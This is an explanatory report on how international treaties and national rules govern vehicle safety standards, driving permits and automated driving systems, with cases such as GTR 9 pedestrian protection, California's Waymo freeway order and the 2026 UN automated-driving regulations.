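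The last two rows come from *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*. The counts do not fairly measure productivity, because the older treaty began forty years earlier and many of its regulations cover single parts such as lamps. Members also do not always meet their duty to report. According to a WP.29 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the secretariat found that some had not sent their status reports or final notifications.

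Countries still use the treaty to develop rules on new subjects. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on a draft GTR for automated driving systems.

### Pedestrian protection, from 1981 to 2026

GTR 9, on pedestrian safety, is a good test of the treaty because the United States helped write the regulation and had no such rule of its own.

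NHTSA had tried twice before to regulate pedestrian protection. In 1981 it proposed limiting the force with which a bumper could strike an adult's lower leg at 20 miles per hour, but later dropped the idea because softer bumpers proved impracticable. In 1991 it held a public meeting on a rule for hoods. Every carmaker that responded said the rule would require at least some major redesign, and NHTSA did not go ahead. Europe and Japan adopted pedestrian rules, and the members of the 1998 Agreement established GTR 9 in 2008, with the EU as its sponsor and NHTSA as a main contributor. WP.29 then turned it into UN Regulation 127 under the 1958 Agreement.

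On 19 September 2024, sixteen years after the vote in Geneva, NHTSA proposed to adopt the part of GTR 9 that protects the head. The proposed test works as follows. A car that hits someone crossing the road usually strikes the leg first, and the upper body then swings down until the head hits the car. The laboratory fires a dummy head at the hood, at speeds and angles that reproduce an impact at 40 km/h. It uses a 3.5-kilogram head to represent a six-year-old and a 4.5-kilogram head for an adult, each on the part of the hood where such a person's head would land. Sensors record the acceleration, from which the laboratory calculates the head injury criterion:

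HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ are any two moments during the impact, in seconds, and a is the average acceleration between them, in multiples of gravity. A steady 100 g for a hundredth of a second gives a score of 0.01 × 100^2.5 = 1,000. That is enough to stop a head moving at about 35 km/h within about five centimeters. If an engine part lies closer than that beneath the hood, the head must stop more abruptly, and the score rises steeply because of the exponent.

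The score must stay below 1,000 over an area equal to at least two-thirds of the hood. On the rest of the test area, where hard parts are difficult to avoid, the limit is 1,700. NHTSA associates a score of 1,000 with an 11% risk of severe brain injury and 1,700 with a 36% risk.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost about three to four dollars per vehicle and prevent about 67 deaths a year, with net benefits of $481 million to $593 million. The cost is low partly because most cars sold in America that are built on international platforms already have hoods designed to GTR 9. The regulation had thus affected much of the American market without being American law, as the California effect would predict. The main exceptions were pickups and large SUVs, which makers design largely for American buyers and which accounted for about 22% of sales in 2020. These vehicles can probably comply too,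 since neither of the two pickups in an earlier series of tests, a 2003 Dodge Ram and a 2005 Chevrolet Silverado, exceeded the proposed limit.

The proposal has not become law. FR Tracker (2024), a database of federal rulemaking, listed two documents for it, dated September and November 2024, both at the proposal stage. Political conditions have since become less favorable. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) found that the department was putting automated vehicles first and giving most other rules low priority. An executive order also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal.

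American buyers have received a rating instead. In November 2024 NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopted most of the pedestrian test methods of Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer crash-test program, for model year 2026 cars. According to Claims Journal (2025), carmakers objected that they had too little time to redesign their cars and that very few vehicles would earn top ratings. NHTSA (2025) then postponed the change by one model year. It released the first results on 18 September 2026 in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, which reports that 102 models from ten makers passed.

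The rating also covers the legs and hips, so its scope is broader than the proposed law's. But a carmaker can still sell a car that fails it. NHTSA noted in 2024 that only about 70% of vehicles had stability control or rear cameras when those features were part of the ratings program but not yet required. A pedestrian doesn't choose the car, so a rating meant for buyers has the same weakness as the label in the Cassis de Dijon case.

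### Whether consensus weakened the rule

The treaty contains some protection against the weak rules that might be expected when any member can block a GTR. It says that GTRs should not lead to lower levels of safety within any member's territory, and it lets members keep stricter rules. A GTR may also offer several levels of strictness, so that a poorer country can adopt a lower one without lowering the standard for others.

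The evidence of weakening in GTR 9 is mixed. Europe and Japan already had similar requirements, and NHTSA considered the text good enough to build a standard on. NHTSA mostly objected that the text was vague. In some places GTR 9 did not make clear how to treat a particular hood shape, and NHTSA had to write more exact definitions and procedures so that manufacturers could certify their own cars. This vagueness may result from the need for consensus, since delegates can agree on a phrase that each of them reads differently. It may equally come from drafters who were used to type approval and expected an examiner to fill the gaps.

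The different readings led to different levels of protection. NHTSA says Regulation 127 requires a smaller part of the hood to meet the 1,000 limit than GTR 9 does under NHTSA's reading. NHTSA also declined to support a proposed amendment that could have reduced the tested area, while the carmakers' American trade group favored the reading behind the proposal. An earlier amendment had already exempted more vehicles with short hoods. The United States did not sign up to that amendment, but it did not object either, and a single objection would have stopped it.

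So interpretation and amendment probably weakened GTR 9 more than the original vote did. But American pedestrians lost much more because the United States had no duty to adopt it. Even a stricter GTR would not have helped them unless NHTSA adopted it.

### Trying to prove equivalence

Countries without a common rule can still base recognition on a finding that their rules are equivalent. The EU and the United States considered this for cars during the talks on a Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, which began in 2013 and stalled in 2016. Carmakers paid for a study to gather evidence.

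The University of Michigan's transportation institute and SAFER, a Swedish vehicle safety center, carried out the study with European partners. Carol Flannagan and colleagues published the results in 2015 as *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*. They tested whether cars built to European rules protect people in American crashes about as well as American cars do, and vice versa.

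Comparing injury rates alone would have been misleading, because Americans and Europeans drive different cars on different roads and have different crashes. The researchers took detailed crash investigations from both regions, with medical records and estimates of how violent each impact was, and made the definitions match. They then fitted one statistical model to the American cars and another to the European cars, each estimating the chance that a crash would kill or seriously injure an occupant. Finally, they applied both models to one set of American crashes and then to one set of European crashes.

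| Crashes | Average risk, US cars | Average risk, EU cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side, American crashes | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side, European crashes | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollovers, American crashes | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollovers, European crashes | 6.7% | 10.3% |

European cars did better than American cars in front and side crashes but worse in rollovers. In American crashes, their risk was about a third lower for front and side impacts and about 80% higher for rollovers.

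The estimates were too uncertain to show which fleet does better when the two groups of crashes are combined. The standard deviation of the European figure of 2.3%, for example, was 1.6 percentage points. Taken at face value, the American figures have European cars doing better by 1.2 percentage points in front or side crashes and worse by 5.7 in rollovers, so the two fleets break even when rollovers make up about 17% of the total. Rollovers are rarer than that in the United States, so the combined average would favor European cars.

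An average would also not tell NHTSA whether to accept a car with nearly twice the risk in a rollover because it is safer in other crashes. People injured in rollovers would not benefit from that trade-off. The models do not isolate the effect of the law either. Makers also design cars for consumer ratings and local taste, so a car's performance may have little to do with the standard it had to meet. The models cover only people inside the car, which leaves out the group for whom the two bodies of law differed most plainly.

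The study therefore showed neither that the two systems were equivalent nor that one was simply better. Equivalence may be easier to establish for a single rule, such as a door-lock test, than for whole cars.

### The trade deals of 2025

Recognition came up again in 2025 in President Donald Trump's tariff negotiations, without a new study of this kind to support it. The three main texts contain different commitments.

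| Partner | Text | Promise on car standards |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Joint statement, August 2025 | Each side intends to accept the other's standards |
| Japan | US executive order, September 2025 | Japan is working to admit American-made, American-certified passenger cars without more tests |
| South Korea | Joint fact sheet, November 2025 | Korea will remove its yearly cap of 50,000 cars per maker admitted under American standards |

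Only the European text provides for mutual recognition. Japan and Korea would each permit more kinds of cars, while the United States would permit the same ones as before. This one-sided arrangement is easier to carry out because the United States has to change nothing. It is also more a trade concession than a finding that the rules are equivalent.

The promise to Europe is harder to keep because American law requires every new car to meet American standards. NHTSA would have to amend those standards one by one to accept a European alternative, or Congress would have to change the law. None of the rulemakings that Sidley describes from the July 2026 agenda would add a European alternative to a standard.

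Road safety groups in Europe, including the European Transport Safety Council, objected that recognition would let in cars without protections that EU law requires. Their clearest example is pedestrian protection, where the US has no standard for hoods, so the EU would be accepting cars that had met none. US road deaths also give the groups reason to worry. Between 2000 and 2020, according to NHTSA, deaths among people inside passenger vehicles fell from 32,225 to 25,536, while pedestrian deaths rose from 4,739 to 6,516. Speed, road design and the growing share of large vehicles also affect these numbers, so they do not measure the effect of the standards alone.

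Most American cars on international platforms already have the safer hoods, so recognition would do little for them beyond saving the cost of a second approval. The vehicles that would gain most are the pickups and large SUVs designed for America, which are the ones that worry the safety groups. The EU has only stated an intention, and it could exclude pedestrian protection from any recognition. This would meet the strongest objection but keep some of those vehicles out.

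### Headlamps that dim for one market

While governments negotiated, carmakers dealt with the differences between their rules themselves. An adaptive headlamp uses a camera to find other vehicles and dims only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers. European drivers could buy such lamps from the early 2010s. The American standard allowed only a low beam and a high beam, so a lamp that mixed the two was illegal. Some carmakers shipped cars to the United States with much the same hardware but with the adaptive function switched off.

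This is a nearly pure example of a regional variant. The lamp behaves differently in each market, but the equipment is largely the same, and the two versions split very late, in software. An extra version therefore cost makers little, and they had no reason to withdraw the feature in Europe just because America forbade it. Some American drivers, however, paid for lamps that could do more than the law allowed.

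NHTSA amended its standard in February 2022 to permit adaptive beams, but it set its own tests, and a system that satisfied the UN regulation did not automatically pass them. A maker therefore still had to adapt and certify its European lamp for America or leave the function off.

In October 2026 the agency began a wider rewrite of its lighting rules. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards* lists alignment with international standards among its aims, and quotes the agency's head as saying the current rules keep makers from using the latest lighting technology. Drivers' growing complaints about glare from powerful LED lamps, reported in Bomey's *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards* (2026), add to the pressure for change. NHTSA plans to negotiate the new text with a committee of up to 18 people from lighting makers, safety organizations,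 research institutes and similar groups, a method it had not used for more than 25 years. Nominations for the committee closed on 9 November 2026.

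## Traffic law and driving permits: a foreign driver obeys local rules

Separate treaties cover drivers, and they divide authority between countries differently from the treaties on lamps and hoods. When a Dutch driver takes the ferry to England, Britain accepts her Dutch license as proof that she can drive and doesn't make her pass a British test. She must still follow British traffic law, which means keeping to the left as soon as she leaves the port.

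This arrangement rests on two UN treaties, the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), which was signed in Vienna and has been in force since 1977. The Vienna treaty replaces the Geneva one between countries that have joined both. The United States and Japan belong only to the Geneva Convention. Mainland China applies neither, so a visitor needs a Chinese license to drive there.

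### What a permit proves abroad

Under the Vienna Convention, a country may issue a driving permit only after checking that the driver has the necessary knowledge and skill. Other members must let her drive on that permit as a visitor, as long as it follows the common format or comes with a certified translation. The international driving permit is little more than a standardized translation and requires no test.

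The convention barely regulates how hard the driving test should be. Permits therefore resemble the Cassis de Dijon rule more than the 1958 Agreement, even though a badly trained visitor endangers other people. This is tolerable probably because visitors are few and soon leave, and because the convention limits what a host must accept. A country can refuse drivers under eighteen, foreign permits whose holders have moved there, and permits its own residents obtained abroad. A Swede who keeps failing the test at home therefore cannot pass an easier one on holiday and use that permit in Sweden. The 1958 Agreement has no such safeguard against manufacturers shopping for the easiest approval.

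The host country can also punish foreign drivers. If a visitor commits an offence for which a local driver would lose his license, the authorities may bar her from driving on their territory, hold her permit until she leaves and notify the country that issued it. As with a type approval, they cannot cancel the permit.

### What each country decides

Members of the Vienna Convention must make their traffic rules conform, at least in substance, to its chapter on the rules of the road. They may add compatible rules of their own. A companion treaty from the same year sets similar requirements for signs and signals.

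| Matter | Common rule | Left to each country |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | All traffic in a country keeps to the same side | Left or right |
| Speed | Drivers suit their speed to the road, weather and traffic | The speed limits |
| Unmarked junctions | Where traffic keeps right, drivers give way to the right | Any priority rule, where traffic keeps left |
| Warning signs | A red-bordered triangle or a yellow diamond | Which of the two |

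Traffic rules still differ widely from place to place. Parts of the German motorway network have no speed limit, while French motorways generally have a limit of 130 km/h. Most of the United States lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. Germany allows it only where there is a green arrow sign beside the light.

A driver can comply with some of these rules everywhere by following the strictest version, such as never turning on red. But no side of the road is legal in both France and England, so a driver has to switch sides when crossing between them. People do this with little trouble: they read the signs, copy the traffic around them and pay a fine if they get it wrong.

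### When the product is the driver

An automated driving system changes this because its maker decides in advance what every car using it will do at a red light in New York. A mistake about local law becomes a product defect as well as a traffic offence. Vehicle approval now addresses part of this problem, since the UN rules of 2026 require automated systems to comply with applicable traffic rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. But no treaty gives the software the equivalent of a driving permit that other countries must accept.

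Article 8 of the Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, which the convention defines as a person. The driver must also be able to control the vehicle at all times. By 2013 this duty had raised doubts even about driver assistance systems, and the carmakers' association OICA proposed new wording, as GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records. An amendment that took effect in 2016 resolved these doubts by treating the duty of control as met if the system complies with UN vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The amendment did not solve the problem of cars without a human driver.

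In 2020 eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a solution in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The members accepted the final version in January 2022, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, and it took effect that July as Article 34 bis. The text appears in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021). A vehicle counts as having a driver while it is using an automated driving system that meets two conditions:

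- The system complies with domestic technical regulations and any applicable international rules on vehicles.
- It complies with domestic legislation on how such systems may operate.

A memorandum by the UK government (2021) welcomed the article because it lets countries allow automated driving while they keep control over safety.

The article has effect only in the country whose rules the system meets. If Germany admitted a driverless shuttle to its roads, the shuttle would count as having a driver under the convention while it was in Germany. If it crossed into France, it would no longer count as having one unless it also met French requirements. A human driver's permit would remain valid in France.

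The difference exists because the Dutch visitor will work out English roads for herself, whereas a system that performs well in Germany may handle a French junction wrongly until somebody reprograms it. France would be unwise to take a German check as proof that the shuttle can follow French rules. But much of driving is the same in both countries, such as noticing a cyclist or braking on a wet road, and a French authority gains less from testing those skills again. Unlike the law on human drivers, Article 34 bis does not separate general skill from local knowledge.

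The Vienna Convention also requires drivers to obey police officers and to stop and help after a crash, but Article 34 bis does not settle who performs these duties when nobody is in the car. The Geneva Convention has no matching article, so the United States and Japan have to rely on their own interpretation of its requirement that a vehicle have a driver.

The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) is responsible for filling these gaps. It oversees the two conventions much as WP.29 oversees the vehicle regulations. In 2018 it adopted a non-binding resolution recommending that automated systems observe traffic rules. A group of experts has since been drafting a separate legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. The United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a session for 8 December 2025, and no agreed text seems to have followed.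 The hardest question for the drafters is likely to be whether one country's acceptance of an automated driver should bind other countries.

### The American version

The United States divides the work in a similar way internally. Federal law governs the vehicle. Where NHTSA has set a safety standard, a state may not apply a different one to the same aspect of performance. States license drivers, write traffic codes and punish offenses. They also honor each other's licenses, so an Arizonan can drive in Los Angeles without taking a California test. Congress has considered a larger federal role in automated driving. The most recent proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would establish federal safety standards for it, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

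California requires the maker of an automated driver to obtain permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers, even if another state has already approved the system. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a maker of driverless cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

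For heavy trucks, the California DMV requires 500,000 test miles at each stage. It accepts up to 400,000 from other jurisdictions if the manufacturer files the same reports on them that California requires for miles driven in the state. The rest must be driven in California. This modest recognition is sensible because it credits general driving experience and still tests the truck on local roads.

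The California DMV's regulation *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* separates federal from state requirements. The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards or has an exemption. It separately certifies that the driving system is designed to follow the California Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except where departing from them makes people safer. It must also promise to have an update ready by the day any change in those laws takes effect, and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its declared area. The maker therefore has to produce a regional version and keep it current with each city's rules.

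Some local rules last only hours. Emergency officials can close an area by sending a carmaker an electronic notice, and the carmaker must, within two minutes, direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

Remote assistants, who advise an autonomous car when it cannot handle a situation, need a valid driver's license, but the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one is acceptable, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A person abroad can therefore guide a car in San Francisco on a foreign license, while the software in the car needs California's permission.

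### A ticket addressed to the maker

Driverless cars sometimes broke traffic rules in California and, according to the Miami Herald, went unpunished. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a violation can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the car's maker. The officer may tell the car's remote operator about the notice, and leaves it with the registration papers in the car. The maker then has 72 hours to send it to the California DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. The DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a maker that doesn't may lose its permit.

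The violation itself carries no specified penalty. The State Assembly's paper contrasts this with a human driver's ticket, which brings a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended license. It is also unclear what the DMV will do with the notices it receives.

A fine would probably matter little to a large company anyway. The notices could be more useful as data. Ten notices for the same illegal turn by one company's cars point to a fault in all of them, whereas ten tickets to ten people for that turn reveal little about other drivers. The DMV needs to receive the notices to use them this way, but police do not have to send it a copy, so it relies on the company to report its own violations.

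A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had already shown how widespread the effects of a shared fault can be. When traffic signals failed, cars belonging to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

### The freeway order

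On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order restricts Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits.

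The DMV called driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), a DMV spokesman said that earlier restrictions and corrective measures, imposed after similar incidents on 18 May, had not stopped Waymo's cars from entering construction zones. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. To get the order lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

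Until the April 2026 rules, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had concealed part of the video. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service in other states too, and never regained the permits. The new rules let the DMV limit a fleet by area, hours, weather or type of road, so Waymo could keep operating on California's city streets.

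The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said it wanted to "evaluate our performance", in a statement quoted in Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

The order may not have been the main cause, though this looks like the California effect. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, when it recalled its cars over construction zones, and the November incidents alone might have led it to pause them again. A company that knows of a dangerous fault has reasons to act everywhere, including federal recall law and the risk of a lawsuit in Texas.

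The effect on other states also depends on the kind of fault. Lane closures apply to drivers in every state, so cars that drive into a closed lane in Burlingame may well do the same in Phoenix. If Waymo's cars had misread a rule specific to California, the company could have corrected the fault only there. The freeway order concerned general driving skill, which states normally trust one another to assess in human drivers. Arizona, Florida and Texas will probably get whatever repair satisfies the DMV, without testing it themselves.

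## The 2026 United Nations regulations on automated driving

In June 2020 WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. A car with such a system steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on a motorway. The driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to traffic jams. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

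Much of Regulation 157 consists of numbers that a technical service can check on a track. One of them applies when a slower car cuts in from the next lane. If the other car's sideways movement was visible beforehand, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. The 6 is a firm rate of braking, in meters per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a delay before the brakes act. The 2 is there because the closing speed falls steadily to zero during braking and so averages half its starting value. For a car closing at 30 km/h, or 8.3 meters per second, the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 meters. The system either stops in time or it doesn't, and every laboratory should get the same answer.

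Regulation 157 also requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is operating, but gives no formula for this. A common rule normally permits the same set of behaviors in every country, but this one requires the car to stay within P₁ in country 1 and within P₂ in country 2. The maker therefore has to build regional variants, even though the wording of the rule is the same everywhere. When one country's authority approves the car, it also vouches for how the car will behave under another country's traffic law.

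In February 2021, GRVA, the working party that drafts WP.29's rules on automated vehicles, discussed whether an authority could do that. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), after a British expert described Britain's discussions on implementing the regulation, an expert from the International Telecommunication Union pointed out that traffic rules have nuances even within a single country. GRVA asked whether a foreign authority would know enough about those nuances. It did not answer the question, and agreed only that its subgroups would have to coordinate.

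### Where the lane-keeping systems went

The question stayed theoretical because carmakers hardly used the regulation across borders. Honda leased about 100 sedans with a traffic-jam system in Japan from March 2021, under national rules that closely matched the regulation. Germany's authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021, and Mercedes began selling it in May 2022. BMW followed in 2024. Both German carmakers restricted their systems in Europe to German motorways, so the German authority only had to judge compliance with German traffic law.

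Other members of the 1958 Agreement had to accept Germany's approval of Mercedes's Drive Pilot, but national traffic law determined whether drivers there could look away from the road. The approval was not valid in the United States, where Mercedes obtained separate permission from Nevada and California in 2023. A later version could drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in early 2026, reportedly because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build.

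That record suggests that a recognized approval is less useful to a manufacturer when each country must also permit the system's use. It provides little evidence about whether foreign authorities can reliably check compliance with local law.

### Why the same content has two legal forms

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two much broader texts, UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) under the 1998 Agreement. They cover every kind of automated driving system (ADS), including motorway systems that hand control back to a driver and taxis without a steering wheel. Driver assistance, where a human supervises throughout, falls under Regulation 171. Regulation 185's scope includes cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

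A single group of regulators, industry representatives and technical experts had worked on both the UN Regulation and the GTR since 2019, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The two share technical content, but neither would have been enough alone. A regulation under the 1958 Agreement would not have reached the United States, China or Canada. A GTR would have reached them but would not have given makers the kind of approval, valid abroad, that European and Japanese makers are used to.

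| | Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the maker's evidence | The type-approval authority, before sale | An assessor, depending on national law |
| Effect of one country's check elsewhere | Members that apply the regulation must accept it | None |
| What happens after the vote | Six months for objections, then binding on members that have not declined | Each country decides whether to adopt it |

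Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, and its delegate welcomed the drafters' decision to take this into account. The carmakers' association OICA praised the result for bridging the two treaties and their different ways of certifying cars.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the treaty gives members six months from notification to object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. Rejection looks unlikely, since the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom support it.

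WP.29 amended roughly 90 older regulations at the same session. Many were written for vehicles with a human driver, and the amendments clarify how they apply to vehicles that may have no driver controls.

### Auditing the company

The new texts first require each maker to run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and recording the decisions. The system must cover the product from development through production to use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, which analyzes the draft GTR, notes that independent auditors from inside and outside the company must review the system periodically.

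An audit of this kind examines whether the company would notice and correct a problem. Auditors might ask who can stop a software release and what happened the last time an engineer reported a near miss. The audit cannot show that a particular car drives well, so the texts also require evidence about the car.

### The safety case

The maker must first define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, known as its operational design domain. These include the area, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. The maker must then show in its safety case that the system is safe in those conditions.

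The maker of a system that drives in cities might claim that it will avoid a child who steps out from behind a parked van. The argument could be that the system slows down whenever a van blocks its view, so that it can always stop within the distance it can see. As evidence, the maker might offer thousands of simulated encounters, a few dozen track runs with a dummy, and recordings of similar moments on public roads. If the simulations assume dry asphalt, they do not support the claim in rain, and the maker must either add evidence or exclude rain from the operational design domain.

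Makers do much of the testing in simulation because nobody can stage thousands of near collisions on a track. The regulations therefore require makers to show that their simulations are credible, in practice by comparing the results with those of track and road tests. The authority judges whether the test environments and evidence are suitable and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests of its own.

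### What replaces a pass mark

GTR 26 contains behavioral rules. Sidley quotes several from the draft, including "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". But the draft has no equivalent of Regulation 157's formula for a car that cuts in. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria.

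Two general standards replace the limits. The system must be free from unreasonable risk, and it must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Both require judgment. For the second, an assessor has to decide how safe a competent and careful driver is, and then whether the maker's evidence shows that the system is at least as safe.

Road testing before sale cannot by itself establish that an automated driving system kills less often than human drivers do. Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. A system that was exactly as dangerous would have a chance of e^(−N/100) of driving N million miles without a death. That chance falls below 5% at about 300 million miles, so a maker would need to test the system for roughly that distance without a single death to show with 95% confidence that it kills less often than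 people do. After a major software update, it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

### Monitoring and reporting

Under the texts, assessment therefore continues after sale. The maker must monitor how its vehicles perform in service and investigate what goes wrong. It must also report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Each vehicle carries a data storage system that records safety-relevant events, protects the records against tampering and lets investigators read them in a standard format.

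This addresses the weakness that the diesel scandal exposed, but it depends on makers reporting their own failures, as do California's notices of noncompliance. The recorder helps because an investigator can compare a report with the car's data.

Regulators are also looking for warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such signs to the drafting group. The researchers used recordings of American drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and tested how well simple measures could separate crashes from normal driving. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A score of 0.883 means that if a crash and a stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the crash would score as riskier on following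 distance about 88% of the time. That is good enough to find patterns in a fleet, though the recorded drivers were human and an automated system may fail in other ways.

### Traffic law in the new texts

The 2026 texts keep the requirement, introduced by Regulation 157, that the system comply with traffic laws. UNECE says that manufacturers must demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing, and real-world trials". The texts do not harmonize the traffic rules themselves.

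Complying with a traffic code is harder to test than braking for a car that cuts in, because legislators wrote traffic codes for people. A code may, for example, require a driver to leave a "safe" distance, or allow a driver to cross a solid line if an obstacle makes it necessary. China has gone furthest in turning such rules into tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and assesses them against 398 criteria, using simulation, closed sites and real roads. Under this method, an automated system must follow the same rules as a human driver in the country of operation.

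The method suggests how much work the short phrase about traffic laws requires. If every country needed a few hundred criteria, a maker selling in thirty countries would face perhaps ten thousand, although many would be nearly identical. An authority in one country could hardly be expert in all of these criteria.

How a maker builds its system also affects the cost. In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Such systems adapt flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but their decisions are hard to explain or reproduce. Changing what they do at a red light in New York may also require new training rather than adding a line to a list of rules. If so, the variants split earlier in development, and each extra one costs more.

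### What granting and receiving authorities owe each other

The granting authority issues an approval, which receiving authorities in other countries then have to handle. For headlamps, the receiving authorities don't need to do anything in advance. But when a car must follow each country's traffic law, they have a reason to comment before the approval, because they know their own roads better than the granting authority does.

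An April 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 157 would let them do so. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), it works in four steps:

1. Before applying, the maker names a single point of contact and the authority from which it expects approval. It also gives brief details of the system and its operational design domain.
2. At least 30 days before granting approval, that authority informs the authorities of all territories where the system can be active.
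3. Those authorities have 30 days to comment.
4. If they disagree, the dispute goes through the procedures of the 1958 Agreement.

In September 2026, GRVA adopted amendments to Regulation 157 that clarify what applies when a system can be active in several territories. GRVA had first asked whether a foreign authority could know the local rules five and a half years earlier. Under the proposal, the authority does not need to know those rules already, as long as it asks about them.

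The 30-day periods are in the proposal for Regulation 157 and should not be assumed to apply to Regulation 185. The 1958 Agreement's general duties, including the fourteen-day consultation on questions of interpretation, apply to both regulations.

Regulation 185 also has a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph also applied to receiving authorities, and Britain replied that it applied only to granting authorities. A small country therefore does not have to qualify as an examiner to admit cars that others have approved. But a country without its own expertise will find it difficult to comment usefully on a foreign safety case, however long it has to do so.

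Receiving authorities also need to know about incidents that happen after approval. Germany has proposed notifying other members of incidents involving Regulation 157 systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DETA incident notifications to Contracting Parties*. Germany wanted to see the corresponding text in Regulation 185 before developing the idea further. Without such notices, a French authority might learn only from the press that a car model used on French roads had failed in Germany.

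### One approval in Germany and France

Suppose the procedure proposed in April 2026 is in force. A maker wants its lane-keeping system to work on motorways in both Germany and France, and it applies in Germany.

Germany and France treat slow traffic differently. German law requires drivers at walking pace to leave a corridor for emergency vehicles between the far left lane and the lane beside it. Since January 2025, French law has let motorcyclists ride between those two lanes when traffic is slow, which German law forbids. So the system must move aside in Germany and allow for motorcycles passing close by on one side in France.

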